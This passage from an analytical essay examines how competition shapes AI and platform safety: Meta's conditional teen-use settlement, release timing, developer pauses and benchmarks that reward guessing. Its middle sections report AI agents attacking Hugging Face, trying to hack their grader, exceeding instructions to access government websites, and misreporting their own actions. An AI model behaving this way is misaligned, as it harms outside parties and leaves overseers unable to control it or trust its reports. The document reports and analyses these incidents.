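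An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, though the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the states will have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents and outside researchers may not learn whether the limits work.

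### What depends on Meta's rivals

Both the money and the safety features are partly conditional. The table combines the terms in Meta (2026) with those in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Term | If Meta acts alone | If its rivals adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
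| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both limits | Five years | Ten years |
| Payment, by Meta's count | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

The stricter daily limit would still let a teenager spend an hour on each app, or two hours in total, so it would affect only those who spend more than an hour on one of them. The longer night block is the clearer improvement.

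Meta says the remaining 30% of the money, about $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok each introducing a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each paying a matching amount. The Associated Press, however, reported that the two companies would split the matching amount. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the settlement itself also names Snap, the owner of Snapchat.

Meta could extend the night block tomorrow by changing the start and end times in its software, but it has agreed to do so only if its competitors do too. This is unusually direct evidence that a company can hold back a safety measure that is ready, for reasons unrelated to engineering.

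Meta's stated reason is that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". If so, a limit that only Meta adopts would reduce teenagers' time on its app by more than it reduces their total use. Suppose a limit removes 60 minutes of a teenager's time on Instagram, and the teenager spends 40 of those minutes on TikTok instead. Meta loses an hour of advertising time, but the teenager's total use falls by only 20 minutes. In the earlier inequality, switching reduces *H*, the harm that the fix prevents, while Meta still bears the cost, *C*. A rule for every platform would prevent more harm and leave Meta's rivals with less to gain.

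A research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* estimated how much difference the other platforms could make. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues applied the settlement's rules to past records of teenagers' app use from a large US study. Meta's apps made up only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on five major platforms. Spangler reported these estimates:

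| Effect of the rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers whom the two-hour limit would affect | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on a heavy-use day | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users whom the midnight block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented on a very late night | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Hale called the figures an "outer limit", and the researchers could not observe switching because no limits were in place when the teenagers used the apps. The large gap in the first row also seems to come from counting time on all five platforms towards a single two-hour limit. If each company set its own limit, a teenager could reach one and move to the next. The estimates show how little of teenagers' time Meta controls, but not how many teenagers would leave its apps.

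The condition does not prove that Meta would lose much by acting alone, either. Meta's lawyers negotiated it during a trial in which the company estimated that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts thought such a sum unlikely or impossible. Meta would owe $5.3 billion more if its rivals joined, so presumably it either thinks equal restrictions on them are worth that much or doubts that they will agree. The condition also lets Meta share the blame for any disappointing results.

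A lawsuit made Meta accept the two-hour limit and the midnight block without waiting for the rest of the industry, but the remaining steps depend on what other companies do. Competition therefore limited how far Meta would go, but it did not prevent all change.

### Whether the rivals have a reason to join

Platformer compares Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding out even though all would gain from cooperating. TikTok and YouTube would have to pay large sums and lose some of the time teenagers spend on them, with nothing offered in return for joining the settlement, and they might gain users by staying out. The settlement's conditional payment goes to the states, which gives state officials a reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for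 a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals.

The threat of lawsuits gives Meta's rivals a stronger reason to change. Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." About a month after Meta's deal, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. Some of its commitments repeat Meta's wording, but Keller considers them considerably weaker. If other states accept similar terms, TikTok could settle its cases and still be less strict than Meta.

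The 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies dealt with holdouts differently. In *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, Gioino (2026) explains that the companies that signed paid less if they lost market share to companies that had not. Meta also pays less if its rivals stay out, but it keeps its $5.3 billion even if it loses no teenage users to TikTok.

### Where feeds and chatbots differ

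The comparison with chatbots is closest where both companies measure success by return visits, but a chatbot's faults can be harder to fix. A platform can lower one weight and leave the rest of its ranking system alone, whereas OpenAI could not return to a less flattering version of GPT-4o without giving up gains in mathematics and coding. A chatbot developer can still change written instructions quickly, but much of a model's behaviour comes from training. Extra use is also worth more to a platform that sells advertising than to a chatbot company that charges a flat subscription.

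In other respects, chatbots may be harder to correct. A chatbot can write a new answer to suit one person, while a feed can only choose from existing posts. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's choices with a chronological feed of tweets from the same accounts. Private conversations have no ready-made baseline, so researchers have to construct one, as they did by comparing chatbots' replies with a Reddit forum's verdicts.

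## How competition affects testing, release dates and safety promises

Some chatbot faults take weeks of training to remove, and if the model has already been released, millions of people may be using it in the meantime. A developer's decision about when a model is ready therefore matters a great deal, and a rival's plans can affect it.

### What a release date fixes

A release date limits which tests a developer can finish. Checking a model's answers to a thousand chemistry questions might take an hour, while checking how it behaves on a week-long job takes at least a week.

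The release date also affects which version the testers see. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. If testers start early, their results may not apply to the version customers get. If they wait for the final version, they have less time to test it.

The release date also limits what the developer can still change. Two days before release, it can add an instruction or a filter. With a month, it can collect new examples and fine-tune the model again. Removing something the model learned in pretraining could take much longer. OpenAI faced this limit with the goblins because GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause.

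Competition can lead a company to shorten testing even if nobody there decides that safety matters less. Suppose a company could run one more week of tests, with a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost it $600 million. The tests are worth $30 million to the company. If a week's delay would cost $20 million in lost sales, the company runs them. If a rival is about to release a similar model and the delay would now cost $50 million, the company skips them, although they are still worth $30 million.

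Automated tests can let a company learn as much about some faults in less time. If a fault appears in one task in 10,000, testers who try 1,000 tasks have only a 10% chance of seeing it, while an automated system that runs 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. But these tests can miss faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users, because none of them measured sycophancy. Speed also helps less when a fault takes time to develop, as when models gave in to a user's false belief far more often after 25 turns than after five.

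Automated tests have a further weakness when used on groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that testing each agent alone cannot always predict how agents behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the cause in place.

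The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of safety by itself. Developers would reveal more by publishing how long each group of testers had with the version customers received, and which tests were unfinished at release. Outsiders could then see whether testers get less time when a rival is about to release a model.

A developer can also release a model in stages. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before releasing it more widely. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. A staged release can help the developer find some faults while few people are exposed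 to them, though trusted partners may not use the model as the public would.

### Danger during testing

Holding back a release protects the public only if the model is safe to test. During an evaluation in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to break into the system grading them, an extreme case of reward hacking.

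As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei has an interest in how people see a competitor's failure. But he writes that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every leading developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. A developer may therefore need to slow its training as well as its releases. Slowing training is more expensive than delaying a release, because it can also delay later models that build on the one being trained.

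### Promises to stop

A developer can try to commit itself in advance by publishing a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards required before it trains or releases a model. When it writes these rules, it doesn't yet know which model will fail a test or how close its rivals will be. A strict rule is therefore easier to adopt than to follow later, when the developer knows what it would lose by pausing.

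The effect of a safety promise depends heavily on whether it is conditional on what competitors do. A developer that promises to pause regardless of its rivals bears the whole cost of pausing and may lose its place in the market. It can limit these losses by reserving the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. But if every developer reserves that right, one careless release allows all of them to relax their safeguards, and standards across the industry can fall to those of the least careful developer.

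The condition can also work in the other direction, as in Meta's promise to tighten its limits on teenagers if its rivals do. The important difference is whether a company follows the strict rule or the loose one while it waits to see what others do.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision was one of the complaints behind a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised in November. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (*AISN #86*).

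The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done. The number of signers shows that the company had lost the trust of many informed people, but not whether its models are less safe than its rivals'. The criticism of the dropped commitment is narrower and easier to assess. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and a company that withdraws the promise as competition intensifies gives people less reason to rely on its other promises.

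In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against Anthropic stopping alone. He says a halt is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise to stop depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders can't check as they could check a test result.

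In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley used illustrative numbers to show how competition discourages a pause. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly, and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet.

The same numbers can justify a delay, though. Suppose a delay would raise the first figure from 80% to 85%, but might let a rival overtake Anthropic. If the chance of that is *q*, the delay is worthwhile when

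*0.85(1 − q) + 0.6q > 0.8*

which means that *q* must be below 20%. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept the delay, and one with a rival close behind can't. So an argument against stopping altogether is not an argument against every pause, even if we accept its premises.

The company's assumption that it is the careful one is also doubtful. Every developer can make this calculation with its own chances at 80% and its rivals' at 60%, and they can't all be right. If they all act on it, they race because each considers itself the safest, and the race may reduce everyone's chances.

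### OpenAI's pauses

In the second half of 2026, two of the leading companies held back models or training runs that they expected to profit from, so competition does leave developers some choice.

| Month in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks for models meant for release, longer for the largest run |
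| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Need for more safeguards, after agents exceeded their instructions | About a month |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No new date announced |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The first slowdown began with a rule in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI describes this level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

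Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its tests, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and slowed Astra's development, as its safety framework required. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, without waiting for proof of one. This is some evidence that a safety framework can affect a company's decisions during a race. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

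On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause in training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked it to the Hugging Face attack. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, and had since resumed part of it. Its largest planned run was still on hold while the company studied smaller runs.

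Altman added that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. By 11 September, five weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that the company was short of computing power. The slowdown therefore delayed this model by some weeks, though it may have delayed the next one by more.

The safeguards also used a lot of computing power. OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitored everything would have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself. Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer. Unlike a two-week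 pause, monitoring reduces the computing power available for other work for as long as it runs.

OpenAI slowed down at an awkward time, when it was well behind its main rival, Anthropic, in sales. Liu cites reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

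Some readers doubted the explanation because outsiders could not verify the new safeguards, and a laboratory could use safety to excuse a training run that had gone badly. That doubt is reasonable for the training pause, since outsiders cannot tell a failed run from a suspended one. It is harder to justify for the Hugging Face attack, which had a victim outside the company.

A shortage of chips could also have made a pause cheaper than it seemed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A company in that position can use chips from a suspended training run to serve customers, so the pause may cost it less than it would have spent on the training. It is not clear whether OpenAI did this.

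At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. OpenAI then paused alone, stopping training of its most advanced models in the week before 28 September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission.

On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which makes an agent more useful but also more likely to look for ways around restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) described the release as cancelled rather than delayed, and reported that the model could also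 give an inaccurate account of what it had done.

This is the OpenAI decision that bears most clearly on competition, because the company gave up its release date after tests found a fault in a nearly finished product. In April 2025, it had released a flattering model despite its testers' unease. But many users like flattery, whereas a business that gives an agent access to its files has every reason to avoid one that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. For the agent's fault, *C* in the earlier inequality, the revenue lost by fixing the fault, may therefore have been small or even negative. The delay shows that OpenAI will wait to fix a fault that customers dislike, but it is weaker evidence of what the company will do about faults that they enjoy.

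The date of the announcement may have mattered too. OpenAI had its developer conference the next day, so it gave up the chance to launch the model there. On the same day, its president was due at the White House for a meeting between AI executives and President Trump, at a time when the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models. Having just held back a model would make OpenAI look more responsible at that meeting. The decision had both a drawback and a benefit for the company, and it is hard to say which was larger.

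KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models that month, with tighter security and no internet access during training. These changes remove one route to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whether or not the models have become less likely to attempt one.

### Anthropic's delay

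In his two essays, Amodei calls for "pacing", which means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and having outsiders confirm that they are safe, without halting technical progress. In the first, from September 2026, he argued that pacing was needed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

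He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. The second step was coordination between companies in democratic countries. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third was coordination between governments, including with China.

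The evaluators in Amodei's first step reduce a company's privacy, but they don't by themselves slow it down. He left the limits on speed to the other steps, which would also bind competitors.

The second essay, published on 30 November, went further, reporting that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the training required better security and alignment than it then had. It wanted to make the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

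Anthropic delayed the start of training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, incorrectly described this as a pause in a release. A company can keep improving and releasing models it has already pretrained, so customers may not notice a delay like this for months. The delay does not show that Anthropic would hold back a finished model.

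Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up almost half its lead. Its lead over Chinese developers, which he put at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, would shrink by 12 to 23%. These are upper limits because they assume that Anthropic learned nothing useful in the meantime and that no rival slowed down. But OpenAI had just lost about a month of training.

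One LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. The evaluators Anthropic had begun to let in could answer the question better if they can see the original training schedule and publish their findings.

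Other changes are more clearly commercial sacrifices. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Moving staff indefinitely shifts the balance between growth and safety more than a six-week wait does, because the staff don't return to their old work in January.

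Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every company. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to follow the same rule. He presents the 14-day period as an experiment, so the gap may close.

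### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened on the day of the announcement. The price would probably have fallen if investors had thought the delay would badly damage the company's position, so the rise is weak evidence that markets can tolerate caution.

It is weak evidence, though. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much its share price normally moves in a day. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which investors might have read as a sign of a large technical lead. The essay also contained several announcements, any of which might have affected the price. A price move at the opening bell can also reverse by the afternoon.

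Even a lasting rise in the share price could have more than one explanation. Investors might value safety, or expect the delay to prevent an expensive theft. They might also have concluded that a company willing to wait six weeks must be far ahead, in which case the rise would reflect its lead rather than its caution. To separate these explanations, we would need to study many delays by different companies and compare each company's share price with those of similar firms on the same day.

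### Leaders, incidents and room for choice

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". In his account, when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits who like it turn down other companies, and he asks them to tell those companies why. He writes that the other companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the same can happen with customers and the press.

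The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled people, and managers quickly notice the harm from losing them. In the earlier inequality, it would increase *R*, the value of a good reputation. But the evidence is one chief executive's experience of his own company's hiring. A stronger test would list the practices that Anthropic adopted first and record when, and whether, each rival copied them. Embedded evaluators are a possible example, since the White House accord recommended similar steps soon after Anthropic committed to them. The accord's recommendation could equally reflect the alarm over the summer's incidents.

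Amodei argues that a company has more influence over its rivals if it leads, but he concedes that staying in the lead also makes the whole field move faster. Critics such as the signers of the November statement think this speedup now outweighs the influence. None of the delays settles that dispute, because the answer depends on how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

The delays show that competition does not always prevent a developer from waiting. OpenAI waited while it was behind in revenue, and Amodei says Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident. Both companies acted before any agreement bound their rivals.

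The weaker claim, that only leaders and frightened companies wait, fits the record better. OpenAI's pauses followed an attack on another company, unauthorised visits to government websites, and failed tests. Anthropic announced its delay after a summer of such incidents across the industry, including some of its own, and less than two weeks after many prominent people had called it unsafe. Although OpenAI trailed Anthropic in sales, both were among the technical leaders, so both had some lead to give up. The delays also lasted only weeks, while leads in the field last months.

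Alarming incidents still matter. They give managers information as well as an excuse to slow down, and slowing down after one is what we would want a company to do. But some faults never produce an alarming incident. When a chatbot takes one side in a family quarrel, for example, nobody has to report it to the police, and no government website records it.

Academics who welcomed OpenAI's September decision disagreed about how much to expect from such choices. Baronchelli compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell a car with faulty brakes, and found it strange that anyone would debate it. Barez thought such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, telling the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

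A harder test would be whether a developer that trails its rivals technically and has had no recent incident would delay a finished model because of a fault its customers like. None of the four delays comes close to meeting all three conditions.

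## How benchmarks reward guessing

Developers also have an incentive, set by no single company, to score well on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions. Buyers, investors and journalists compare models by these scores and by their places on leaderboards, which rank models by score. For example, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put the model's narrow win over Claude Opus 5.5 in the headline. A developer may therefore leave out a fix that would help users if it lowers the model's scores.

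The clearest example is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something plausible but false.

### When a guess pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Any chance above zero gives guessing the higher average score. Over 1,000 questions with a 30% chance each, a model that always guesses gains about 300 points and makes about 700 false statements.

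Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). The same 30% guess now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know. A guess with an 80% chance still pays, earning 0.2.

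How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the question, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. The researchers therefore want testers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, an honest refusal could still score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. They argue that adding one more test for hallucination would not be enough. A single test can stop a model from starting too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests, but admitting uncertainty instead of guessing lowers its scores on nearly all of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask result applies here to a whole industry, since the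 tests measure right answers and mostly ignore restraint.

### Where the false answers come from

Kalai and colleagues use benchmark scoring to explain why models keep guessing, and a separate statistical account of pretraining to explain why models produce false answers in the first place. Companies and markets play no part in the pretraining account.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" relates writing to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. It proves that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that task, provided its probabilities match the training text reasonably well. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

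Later training can change how the model handles these gaps. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. So although errors are close to unavoidable after pretraining, a developer can still teach the finished model to abstain, or decline to answer.

### A fix that lowers the score

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the older model first, even though the newer model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower and its accuracy only 2 points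 lower.

The researchers' April 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this incentive on four leading models. As a simple fix, each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows average scores before and after the fix.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
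|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix made every model look worse on ordinary accuracy but better once the researchers stated the scoring rule. The third column is weaker evidence than it seems because, with no penalty for errors, the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The second and fourth columns are stronger evidence that a penalty makes the fix worth adopting.

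Stating a penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark that charges for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. The firm reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a "hallucination rate":

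*wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)*

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly, not among all those it answers. A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% answers about 21 of the other 35 wrongly.

A low rate doesn't make a model's answers reliable, either. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%, but Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. When either model gave a clearly right or wrong answer, it was right only a little over 40% of the time.

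By autumn 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 50% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, and its GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

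These companies compete for many of the same buyers, and journalists compare them on the same tests. If those tests left developers no choice, we would expect similar rates. Caution also didn't prevent Argon from competing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, partly because it hallucinated less.

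The spread weakens any claim that benchmarks force developers to build models that guess, because any of them could use the public method of checking two answers against each other, though it takes extra computing. The spread doesn't prove that OpenAI chose its 59%, since Google may have a better method for making a model recognise what it doesn't know, one that its rivals don't have yet. Three of the four researchers behind the scoring argument worked at OpenAI, and it is more comfortable for the company to attribute guessing to tests everyone uses than to its own decisions.

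### Whether new scoring rules changed models

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. It removed three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding and added others, including AA-Omniscience, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains. If scoring rules drive behaviour, guessing should have fallen afterwards.

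The hallucination rate of Google's models fell steeply. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave Gemini 3 Pro a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, which imply a hallucination rate above 80% in late 2025. Less than a year later, Argon's rate was 4%.

The other two companies' rates fit the prediction less well. OpenAI's rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's was about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, 36% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for Opus 5.5. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev that quotes Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis removed easier questions in October 2026, so small changes mean little, though the removal could hardly account for the change in Google's rate.

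For much of this time, benchmarks gave little reward for admitting ignorance instead of guessing. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 ranked first for overall intelligence in April 2026 although it admitted ignorance less often than its peers.

The current version of the index is stricter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists weights of 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for a low hallucination rate. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises the expected index score only if it has at least a 59% chance of being right, whereas under accuracy alone any chance of being right is enough.

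Reducing Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to 4% would add 2.75 points to its index score, minus whatever it lost by giving up lucky guesses. That is large relative to the gaps between the top models. Astra scored 62 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to 极客公园's Chinese report *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), which also noted that Astra's hallucination rate had risen. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put a Google model third with 61.

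OpenAI would probably have scored higher on this index by making Astra more cautious. One possible reason it didn't is that the stricter version appeared only weeks before Astra. Another is that most of the index still consists of tests that give no credit for declining a task. We can't judge the new rule until we see models that developers trained after October 2026.

Kalai and colleagues wanted testers to change the established benchmarks, and a few have begun to. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, and Artificial Analysis now runs multiple-choice questions from it with an option to decline. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. It counts neither test towards its main index.

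Buyers also have information besides rankings. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that most user feedback on Astra was negative despite its high scores. If OpenAI loses customers over such complaints, they could influence its models more than a few points on an index would.

### What abstaining costs

A model that declines too often is of little use. Argon had a 4% hallucination rate, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and given no answer, or only a partial one, to about half or more.

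Carbon and Opus 5.5 show the trade-off more clearly. Their net scores of 54 and 48, together with their hallucination rates, imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus 5.5 answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. A buyer should prefer Carbon's answers if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That is surely true of drug doses, but may not be true of suggestions the buyer will check anyway.

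These figures probably overstate how much abstaining would hurt a finished product, because the test gives models no tools. A chatbot that recognises a gap in its knowledge can search the web. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models may suit products with search even when they know less. But if the search finds nothing, a model still has a better chance of scoring on an ordinary benchmark by making up an answer than by abstaining.

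Penalties for wrong answers can also reward a useless model. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results, with a net score of 0. In practice, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

### Choosing which score to publish

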